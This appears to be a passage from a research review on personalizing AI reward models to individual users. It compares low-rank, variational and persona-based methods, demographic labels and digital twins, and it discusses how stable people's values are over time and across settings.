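Three choices are too few to estimate the weights precisely. The approximate standard errors are 1.9 and 1.6, so even the sign of the warmth weight is in doubt. With a penalty ten times as strong, the weights shrink to 0.7 and −0.1, and the chance that the user picks the warmer of two equally detailed answers goes from 27% to 47%. To reduce this uncertainty, Shenfeld and colleagues' system generates the pair of answers for which the prediction could be most wrong, given the weights that are still plausible for that user, and asks the user to choose between them.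 They report that 10 to 20 of these choices are enough, and that real users preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on users who were not in the training data. In PersonalLLM, the first dataset in the table, ten existing reward models score each answer, and each simulated user's score is a weighted average of those ten scores.

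| Test | Choices from each new user | Single reward | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least informative, because those users fit LoRe's assumptions exactly. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead over a single reward fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each existing user supplied 150 training comparisons instead of 100. The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large given that each new user provided only about four choices. Part of that gain may come from basis rewards that predict everyone's choices better, but the personal weights also seem to contribute, since accuracy for new users rose as they gave more examples.

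A related method, from *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shares structure inside the reward model itself. It gives each user an adapter made of two thin matrices, one of which is the same for everyone. On Reddit summaries, it predicted 74.7% of choices correctly, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method tested.

### Learning the directions without names

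LoRe has to know which choices came from the same person. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) build the basis without this information in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. For each comparison, they subtract the numerical summary of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes a basis reward in the resulting "decomposed reward model".

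The method doesn't need names because it barely uses the choices at this stage. If z is the difference for one comparison, the analysis uses the average of zzᵀ. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z and leaves zzᵀ unchanged. Apart from the effect of centering the data, the directions therefore depend on which answers people compared and how the underlying model summarizes them. The leading directions are the ones along which answers differ most, but people may disagree more along other directions.

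Choices come in when the system weights the directions for a particular user:

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ).

Lᵢ is the average of −ln p over the user's choices, where p is the probability that direction i gives to each choice. The user's weights on the directions are positive and sum to one. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so Luo and colleagues note that both a direction and its opposite need consideration. If the basis includes both, the user's net weight on a direction is its weight minus the weight on its opposite, which can be negative.

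Because Lᵢ is an average and not a sum, more choices make the weights more reliable without making them more concentrated. A direction that assigns nearly 100% probability to every choice the user made gets about twice the weight of one that always assigns 50%, whether the user has made five choices or five hundred.

With five examples of each criterion in RPR, the method raised accuracy from 71% to 90% on the smaller of two reward models. Random directions weighted in the same way reached 85%, so most of the gain came from having many different directions and a few examples for choosing among them. On the larger model, a single reward scored 84%, the better of two sets of random directions scored 88%, and the principal components scored 93%.

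*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to simulated driving and robotics. Its method, P3L, trains its own encoder because no large pretrained model was available to summarize the recordings. The anonymous version hides different parts of the same recording and trains the encoder to place the resulting copies close together, away from other recordings. A second version uses data on who made each choice to place recordings that the same person preferred close together. The table compares both versions with a single reward and with variational preference learning (VPL), the main variational method. Each simulated user cared about one objective.

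| Task and measure | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, choices predicted | 55% | 52% | 94% | 93% |
| Kitchen with two tasks, choices predicted | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Kitchen with two tasks, task completed | 27% | 36% | 33% | 83% |
| Kitchen with four tasks, choices predicted | 55% | 52% | 72% | 78% |
| Kitchen with four tasks, task completed | 0% | 10% | 5% | 66% |

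Anonymous data were enough to predict choices between recordings, but not to make the kitchen robot do what its user wanted. The same could happen with language models, but most of these studies of language models measure only how well a reward model predicts choices.

### From past choices to a distribution

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced VPL. Its encoder reads a set of choices Dᵤ from user u and outputs a bell-shaped distribution q(z | Dᵤ) over embeddings z. The reward model then scores answers with a sampled z as an extra input. Training the two networks together maximizes

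E[ln P(choice | z)] − β · KL(q(z | Dᵤ) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards embeddings that help predict the user's choices. The second penalizes moving the user's distribution away from a standard bell curve, which is the same for every user. This penalty keeps all users in one region of the space, so a new user's embedding is likely to fall where the reward model has had some training. In one dimension, the penalty for a distribution with mean m and standard deviation s is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²), which is 0 for the standard curve and 0.82 when m = 1 and s = 0.5.

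The penalty strength β has to be small. With β = 1, fully separating two equally common types of user adds a penalty of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For groups P and Q from the earlier example, knowing a user's type improves the log-probability of a choice by only 0.275 on average, so the penalty would exceed the benefit for a single choice.

In the original tests, simulated users valued either helpfulness or honesty, and VPL predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 50% for a single reward. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. VPL remained more accurate when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in the users' past choices. The distribution also shows how uncertain the system is about a user. In a simulated control task, the system needed half as many questions when it chose them to reduce that uncertainty. But no real users took part, and the system learned about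 each new user from answers to a fixed set of survey questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines the two approaches. An encoder turns a user's choices into a distribution, and the user's weight on each basis reward depends on how close this distribution is to the one representing that reward. The method outperformed LoRe, PAL and VPL on three benchmarks. It also moves predictions towards 50% when a user's weights are spread over basis rewards that disagree. For a user with 0.6 of P and 0.4 of Q, it would lower the blended prediction from 68% to about 63%, close to the 62% that a finite mixture gives when the user's group is unknown. This adjustment makes sense if the spread reflects doubt about the user, but if the user really is a consistent blend, the method treats their preferences as uncertain even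 though they are well understood.

### Posterior collapse

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) showed that VPL can stop personalizing altogether. The encoder gives every user nearly the same distribution, and the reward model stops using the embedding and applies one shared reward function to everyone. Statisticians call this posterior collapse, because the distribution after seeing a user's choices (the posterior) is no different from the one before. The system still collects choices and computes an embedding for each user, so the failure is easy to miss.

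Kim and Kim detect this collapse with a swap test. They exchange the chosen and rejected answers in a user's comparisons, which creates a fictitious user with opposite tastes, and give both sets to the encoder. The average embedding changes sign in a working model but stays the same in a collapsed one, even though the two users disagree on every comparison. The spread stays the same in both models. They also replaced the user's embedding with random noise, and the collapsed model's predictions hardly changed.

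They suggest two causes. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress into a few numbers, so the embedding is unreliable early in training. The reward model also receives the full prompt and both answers, and it can predict the user's choice fairly well from those alone. Once the model stops using the embedding, even a tiny penalty pulls every user's distribution towards the standard curve.

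With four types of user, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength tested, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, on both language models. With two types, it collapsed only at the weakest penalty, so a strong penalty can't be the whole explanation. A larger language model didn't prevent collapse. In a simple case where users disagreed only about cats and dogs, the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed in the swap test but the 3-billion-parameter model did not. Kalra and colleagues also saw VPL collapse in robot tasks with long recordings.

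The remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), makes the swap test part of training. It penalizes the model unless opposite users get opposite average embeddings with the same spread. SPL also lets the distribution take more complicated shapes than a bell curve, and it adjusts how strongly the embedding affects the score. The table gives the share of choices each method predicted.

| Language model and users | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
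|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, cats and dogs | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 3 billion parameters, two types | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, four types | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, cats and dogs | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| 8 billion parameters, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| 8 billion parameters, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

SPL never collapsed, and between 70% and 97% of its embedding's dimensions varied noticeably from user to user. It added less than 2% to the training time. The gain was about five points with four types but only one point with two.

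The results for two types also show that an embedding can avoid collapse without containing anything useful about the users. At the penalty strength used in the table, about 90% of VPL's dimensions varied between users, yet VPL predicted choices no better than a single reward.

VPL probably did much better in the original paper because the data was easier. Poddar and colleagues had removed comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed. A single reward model scored 50% in their tests and 62% in Kim and Kim's, which suggests that the user types agreed more often in Kim and Kim's data.

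### When differences between users help

Data from other people can teach a system which qualities matter, but only if those people differ in the right ways. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies this condition for the low-rank model. A system repeatedly answers a fixed set of users, observes their choices and refits the basis and the weights. Its regret in each round is how much lower the user's own reward is for the answer it ranks first than for the best answer. If users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, according to Kang, it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

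The condition is that the users' choices, taken together, must reveal every hidden quality that could change someone's best answer. This always holds if the users' weight vectors point in as many independent directions as there are qualities. For example, if the qualities are detail and warmth, two users with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) are enough. If every user has weights (1, 1), adding more users doesn't help, because their choices reveal only the sum of the two qualities.

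The claim that diversity is necessary is weaker than it looks. Kang also assumes that each user's best answer leads the runner-up by a fixed margin. Together with the paper's technical assumptions, this already guarantees the condition for the users in the data. An error in the basis that doesn't show up in any current user's choices changes none of their scores, and so none of their best answers. Kang's theorem for learning from stored data reaches a similarly fast rate without assuming diversity.

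Diversity matters more clearly for people who join later. Suppose everyone in the training data has weights of (1, 1), and a newcomer wants detail without warmth. Nothing in the training data separates the two qualities, and if the basis stays fixed, no number of answers from the newcomer can separate them. Kang's theorems don't cover newcomers, but in practice a developer may help future users more by recruiting a few people with unusual combinations of tastes than by recruiting many similar people.

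In Kang's simulation, with ten users and ten hidden qualities, regret builds up early and then almost stops growing. The simulation ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 per user, which is far more than any real person would answer. The simulated users also met the diversity condition, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without it.

### Inspecting a vector

Embeddings can make finer distinctions than a handful of groups, and nobody has to accept a label. But they need enough data to place each person. PRISM's participants had an average of 5.7 conversations each. In the simulated robot test described earlier, groups outperformed two embedding methods. Kim and Kim acknowledge that separate comparisons can burden users and suggest learning from ordinary conversation instead.

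The weights are also hard to interpret, because different weights can describe the same person. Take the user with weights of 2.5 on detail and −1.0 on warmth. If training had found the basis rewards "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth" instead, the weights would be 0.75 and 1.75. Every prediction would be the same, but neither weight would be negative. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that any such change of basis fits the data equally well. Their penalty on large weights fixes the scale but still allows any rotation.

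Naming the directions after training helps only partly. Luo and colleagues searched their first 100 directions for the best match to each criterion in RPR. One direction picked the more humorous answer 96% of the time, while the best of 100 random guessers would score about 64% on a test of that size. But it was also among the best for user-friendliness, at 80%, so neither "humor" nor "user-friendliness" would describe it exactly. They didn't examine all of their 2,048 or 4,096 directions by hand, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

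A system can still make an embedding open to challenge by showing the predictions it produces. It could show a user a few pairs of answers, say which one in each pair it expects them to prefer, and let them correct it. Each correction gives the system a new comparison for updating the embedding. An auditor can run the swap test, or check whether predictions get worse when the system uses another user's embedding. Finding out whether the numbers stand in for age or religion is harder, because the auditor needs those labels for at least a sample of users, and a developer may have chosen embeddings to avoid collecting them.

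## How well do group labels and personal histories predict what one person wants?

Embeddings and expert weights both require choices from the user, and a new user hasn't made any. A demographic label is available sooner because a developer can ask for age or country at sign-up. The label's usefulness depends on how much the people who share it differ.

Suppose two equally large groups differ by half a standard deviation in how much they like blunt answers, and that preferences within each group follow a bell curve. A survey of a few hundred people would easily detect this difference. But a guess from the label alone about which side of the midpoint between the two averages a person falls on would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The midpoint is a quarter of a standard deviation from each average, so the probability of a correct guess is Φ(0.25) = 0.60, where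 Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The label accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much people like blunt answers, and the rest lies within the groups. The averages would have to be 2.6 standard deviations apart for the guess to be right 90% of the time.

### Group differences in ratings of AI answers

Group averages differ. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were highly offensive.

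The percentages reported for group differences are changes in odds, not in the share of people who agree. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did (odds ratio 0.82), conservatives rated them 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did (1.27), and Black participants rated them 44% higher on it than White participants did (1.44). If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 means that about 45% of comparable men do. If half of White participants agree that an answer is emotionally aware, a ratio of 1.44 means that about 59% of comparable Black participants do.

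Age had the largest significant effect. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds of finding an answer helpful than people aged 18 to 30. The regression assumes a continuous scale behind the ratings, and on that scale the two groups differ by at most 0.29 standard deviations. Using age group to predict which side of the midpoint between the two groups' averages a single rating falls on would therefore be right about 56% of the time. Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

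People within a group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For toxicity ratings, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and it was 0.38 among both men and women.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven language models on each group's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings had a similar advantage over those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's. A model can therefore learn a group's average standards. However, GPT-4o-mini scored all the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that liberals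 as a group, or any particular liberal, would prefer the model trained on liberals' ratings.

### Demographic attributes and individual records

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well labels predict individual ratings. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans, who had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of short texts. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings from one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the person's age, gender, race and education; the text with an arbitrary number identifying the person; or all of these together.

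For new texts rated by people in the training data, the four attributes improved predictions slightly and the identification number improved them much more. The number itself carries no information about a person, but it lets the model connect that person's ratings. Including the attributes along with the number made no substantial difference. For people who were not in the training data, neither input helped much.

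To find out why the attributes helped with familiar people, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data with people who shared a common one. The intimacy dataset, for example, had 16 White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less. The gains came mainly from people with unique combinations, whose attributes worked as another identification number. The model had learned little about how age or race relates to ratings.

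Part of the advantage of individual records may not carry over to predicting choices between AI answers. Some people give low ratings to everything, and a model can learn this habit from about 30 ratings, which is roughly what each person contributed to the training data in four of the five datasets. But someone who rates every text one point lower than average still ranks the texts in the usual order, so knowing the habit doesn't help predict which of two answers they prefer. An earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite, with demographic information improving predictions and identification numbers making them worse.

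### A blind test with returning users

Most methods covered so far have been tested on stored choices or simulated users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had real people judge models adapted to them. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once on any subject, once on their values, once on a controversy and once on their emotional wellbeing.

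The first model was the standard Llama 3.1 8B. The second was trained further on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third had the same kind of training plus an embedding for each user, built as a weighted sum of shared vectors. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt, which contained only demographic details for half the participants and also included a GPT-4o summary of the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings for the other half.

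| Model | Chosen as best after one reply | Average rating compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled preferences, with a user embedding | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three-quarters of the rating gain came from training on other people's preferences, and the individual embedding added only 1.5 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants may have shared many preferences. The pooled model may also have personalized indirectly, because people who ask similar questions may want similar answers. Outdated data is a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote in 2023 still described them.

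The demographic prompt had the lowest average rating, 52, compared with 59 for the prompt with a summary and 65 for the model with user embeddings. The standard model's average works out to about 59, so the summary didn't improve ratings and the demographic details seem to have lowered them.

Reply length may explain some of these results. First replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted models, 306 for the standard model and 355 for the two trained models, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. When the analysis adjusted for length, the model with user embeddings kept a significant advantage over the standard one, the pooled model lost more of its lead, and the prompted models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. Stating someone's age and job may therefore have hurt mainly because it led to shorter replies.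 The prompted models were also small by current standards, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger models.

### Where simulated users went wrong

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics and their own description of their values and preferences. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants. When they instead judged transcripts of the real conversations, they reversed the top two.

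They did much worse at matching individuals. They picked the same favorite as the real person 40% of the time from the transcripts and 32% of the time from their own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but participants ranked their highest-rated model first in 69% of trials.

Some of the errors were unrelated to values. In their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first model in the list highest 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while real people showed only a slight preference for the last position. Simulated users raised subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, but only real people brought up abortion or Israel and Palestine.

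GPT-4o is an old model, and there are more advanced ways to simulate users. But these results are a reason to be careful with the evidence for personalization methods, because a simulation that identifies the best model for a population can still be a poor test of whether a method serves each person in it.

### Personas and learned preferences on one benchmark

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared several methods for predicting the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that seemed open to personalization, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed. This filtering removed the easy cases, so all the scores are low.

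The paper's method, SynthesizeMe, turns a user's past choices into a prompt. A language model generates a possible reason for each choice, keeps the reasoning that led to correct predictions, and uses it to write a short persona. The prompt combines this persona with a few informative past choices. The table gives the accuracy of each method with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
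| AI judge with no information about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| AI judge with demographics | not available | 54.1% |
| AI judge with a list of remembered facts | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| AI judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Reward model trained on everyone's choices | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The reward model trained on everyone's choices beat every personalized method by at least six points, except when SynthesizeMe was added to that same model. It had an advantage because it was trained on the full, unfiltered datasets, while the AI judges had no training on them. But adding personas and examples to this model didn't change its accuracy by more than the margin of error, so personal information contributed little once the model had learned what users of each site generally prefer. The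 comparison left out LoRe, which had done much better than PAL on PRISM in its developers' tests.

The ranking of PAL and VPL isn't stable. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, PAL scored 60.6% on Chatbot Arena and VPL scored 56.7%, but each score has a margin of error of nearly six points. On PRISM, VPL scored about 58% with both language models.

Longer histories improved predictions. With a 70-billion-parameter model, SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional choice in a user's history, and five choices were enough to beat the judge given no information about the user. Demographics were less reliable, raising the AI judge's accuracy on PRISM by 3.3 points with the smallest model but lowering it slightly with the largest.

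### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that is given extensive information about one real person and tries to answer new questions as that person would. Twins show how far a rich personal history can improve on a label. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) draws on two-hour interviews that an AI conducted with 1,052 American adults, who also completed surveys. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to General Social Survey questions. The researchers withheld the target questions and removed those that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions.

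| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Survey | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Demographics, with a model trained on other people's answers | 62.2% |
| Interview and survey, with a model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

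How consistently people answer the same questions puts a practical limit on how accurately a model can predict their answers. That limit is about 20 points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A model given only demographics closed 5% of that gap, while one given both the interview and the survey closed 67%. Training on other people's answers to the same questions raised the 67% to 79%, but did little for the model that had only demographics.

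Studies of twins often divide accuracy by people's consistency, which can make weak predictions look better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites normalized scores of 0.83 for interviews and 0.74 for demographics from an earlier version of the study. In the current data, giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5 = 0.75, about the same as the earlier demographic score.

A larger set of tests had more disappointing results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer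 and the twin's, as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures how well the twins distinguish between people on each outcome.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full history was not significantly more or less accurate than demographics. It improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is weak. Overall results were similar with other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro. In the opening example, where the groups are half a standard deviation apart, the label has a correlation of 0.24 with people's taste for bluntness.

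The two studies measure accuracy differently, but their results probably also differ because the personal histories were not equally related to what they were used to predict. Park and colleagues mostly used people's accounts of their lives and views to predict other social and political attitudes, while Peng and colleagues used personality tests and reasoning problems to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations. The same pattern appears within the Park study, where interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of choices in economic games played for real money. An assistant's record of which recipes someone liked, however long, may therefore be a poor guide to how they want to discuss a bereavement.

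Rare views are especially hard to predict. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) built personas from the survey histories of people in LISS, a long-running Dutch panel, and tested them on the same people's later answers. The personas improved the match to the overall distribution of answers but remained limited at predicting individuals. They did best on questions where people varied little and for people with common patterns of answers, whom a single shared model already serves well.

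A population simulated from demographics can also match the average answer to every question without resembling the real respondents individually. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one across 100 survey questions, on a scale where 1 means as close as another sample of real people would be. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey. Drawing each answer independently from the real distribution for that question did better, at 1.16, even though this method ignores every connection between a person's answers.

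### Moving from the label to the individual

A system doesn't have to choose between a group average and a personal record. Partial pooling combines them and gives the personal record more weight as it grows:

estimate = w · (person's own average) + (1 − w) · (group average), with w = n / (n + s²/v).

Here n is the number of ratings from the person, s² is the variance of the noise in a single rating, and v is the variance between people in the same group. The personal record gets more weight when the person's ratings are consistent and when members of the group differ widely.

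Suppose a scale measures how blunt people like their answers to be. One group averages 50 and the other 55, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, so the groups are again half a standard deviation apart. The noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20, so s²/v = 400/100 = 4. A new user belongs to the group that averages 55, so the system starts with an estimate of 55. The user then gives four ratings that average 35. The weight on the user's own average is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, and the new estimate is 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 55 = 45. After 16 ratings with the same average, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 39.

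The next table shows the typical error of each approach in this example, measured as the root mean square. The approach in the last column pulls the estimate towards the average of the whole population, so it doesn't use the label.

| Ratings from the user | Label only | Own average only | Partial pooling with the group | Partial pooling with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | none | 10.0 | 10.3 |
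| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 36 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The label beats the user's own average until the fourth rating, and the average is clearly better after that. Partial pooling is at least as good as either throughout. But the last two columns are nearly the same, because most of the benefit comes from pooling with other people and very little from knowing which group the user is in. In this example, the label is worth about a quarter of a rating. Even if the groups were two standard deviations apart, it would be worth only two ratings. A group that an algorithm finds from people's choices can be worth more, but the system needs some of the user's own choices to place the user in it.

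The experiments follow roughly the same order. Orlikowski and colleagues found that, for people with no history, labels added almost nothing to a model trained on everyone's ratings. With five choices to learn from, SynthesizeMe did slightly better than an untrained judge, and with about 30 ratings per person, individual records predicted clearly better than labels. In the simulated robot tests described earlier, individual models needed more than 50 labels per user to overtake group models. Individual models need more data to do this when each has many parameters to fit and learns from only one user.

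Many personalization methods include some partial pooling, such as the penalty on large weights in a low-rank model. A prompted language model has no such setting, and Peng and colleagues suspect that their twins stayed too close to the underlying model's default answers. They cite the fact that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This isn't conclusive, because good estimates from limited data should vary less than people's actual answers. If the available information has a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, the most accurate predictions would vary only a fifth as much as the answers. The narrow spread is a problem for researchers who want to simulate a realistic population, but it may be right for an assistant meant to avoid large mistakes about one user.

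The formula also assumes that all of a user's ratings measure the same preference. For the user who wants bluntness at work and gentleness at home, the system would need a separate estimate for each setting, partially pooled with the other. The right amount of pooling would depend on how much that person's preferences vary between settings.

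## Does the same person keep the same values from one setting to another?

A user may choose a blunt answer on Monday and a gentle one on Thursday for several reasons. They may have chosen carelessly on one of the days, or changed their mind in between. They may want bluntness about work and gentleness about family. Or they may have had no settled view until the assistant asked and formed one on the spot, which psychologists call constructing a preference. The two answers alone don't show which of these happened, but the right response depends on it. A system should average out carelessness, follow a lasting change, keep separate estimates for separate settings, and treat a newly constructed preference as provisional.

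### How repeated questions separate the causes

Suppose many people rate how much they like bluntness, and the ratings have a variance of 100. Lasting differences between people account for 40 of this, their individual reactions to the setting for 20, slow changes in their views for 10, their reactions to the wording for 10, and noise for 20. If everyone answers twice, the correlation between the two sets of answers is the share of the variance that they have in common.

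| What differs between the two occasions | Variance in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the day | 80 | 0.80 |
| Ten years have passed | 70 | 0.70 |
| The wording | 70 | 0.70 |
| The setting | 60 | 0.60 |

Asking again within days gives a correlation of 0.80, so noise accounts for a drop of 0.20 from a perfect correlation of 1. Changing the setting as well lowers the correlation to 0.60, so settings account for another 0.20. A developer who only compared answers about work with answers about family would find 0.60 and might attribute the whole 0.40 drop to the setting, though half of it is due to noise.

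A shift that affects everyone equally doesn't change a correlation. If everyone wants 10 points less bluntness about family, the average moves but people keep their places relative to one another. Constructed preferences are also harder to detect than the table suggests, because answering once can settle a person's view. Their answers should then become more consistent with repetition, whereas noise should stay about the same.

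### Stability over years

In long-running surveys, people repeatedly rate how important various values are to them, and researchers check whether those who rate a value unusually highly in one wave do so again in the next. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports correlations between ratings in different waves for Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020. They averaged 0.53 between neighboring waves, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first wave and the last.

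The small drop over twelve years suggests that lasting change is slow. If the lasting part of people's values changes at a constant rate, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.55 between two answers with no time between them. The correlation between the lasting part at the start and at the end of the twelve years would be about 0.80. Noise and passing influences therefore explain much more of the mismatch between waves than lasting change does.

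Other surveys give broadly similar results. In German data that began when participants were 21 on average, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* found correlations of 0.43 to 0.72 between waves for three of four broad groups of values, and these mostly rose as people aged. The fourth group, concern for other people, was the least stable at first but also became more stable. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for the same four groups. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier average correlations of 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. The samples and questionnaires differ, but a fall of that size suggests that some influences last for weeks or months before they fade.

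None of this is much evidence about whether people keep the same values from one setting to another. In the Dutch survey, for instance, people say how important equality or an exciting life is as a guiding principle in general. Someone could give the same answer every year and still act on different values at work and at home.

### Values in the moment

*Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes value traits, what matters to a person in general, from value states, what matters to them during one activity. The researchers collected reports from 374 people on 13,873 activities. The ranking of values during these activities differed substantially from the general ranking, and the researchers conclude that value states depend more on the situation than on value traits.

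In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) used a phone app to prompt each person seven times a day for a week. The app asked what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, whether they had chosen to do it, and how important each of nine values had been. Among the activities people had chosen to do, traveling by car, bus, train or plane made up 21% of those rated highest for avoiding danger. Watching television made up 23% of those rated highest for enjoyment, and cooking made up 12% of those rated highest for helping loved ones. Someone can cook for their family and then worry about safety on the bus without any change in their values.

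The measurements are rough, though. Each value had only one question, and the question for power asked how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself". Sleeping and eating made up 22% of the activities that scored highest on it, though neither has much to do with power over people or resources. The participants were Polish, mostly women, and 24 years old on average. The percentages also pool activities from many people, so they don't show how much any one person's priorities change.

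Momentary values follow a pattern. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, repeated the week of prompts up to three times, five to seven weeks apart. The way momentary values rose and fell together within people was stable over time, which would be unlikely if the variation were mostly noise.

### Bringing one identity to mind

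Activities differ in many ways at once, so some researchers have tried to change only which part of a person's identity is on their mind. In *Social Identity and Preferences* (2010), Benjamin, Choi and Strickland had people fill in a background questionnaire before choosing between smaller payments now and larger ones later. Asian Americans chose more patiently when the questionnaire drew attention to their ethnicity. Drawing attention to gender made no difference. LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk reported in *The Conflicting Choices of Alternating Selves* (2010) that people's choices moved towards the values of whichever identity a survey had just brought to mind.

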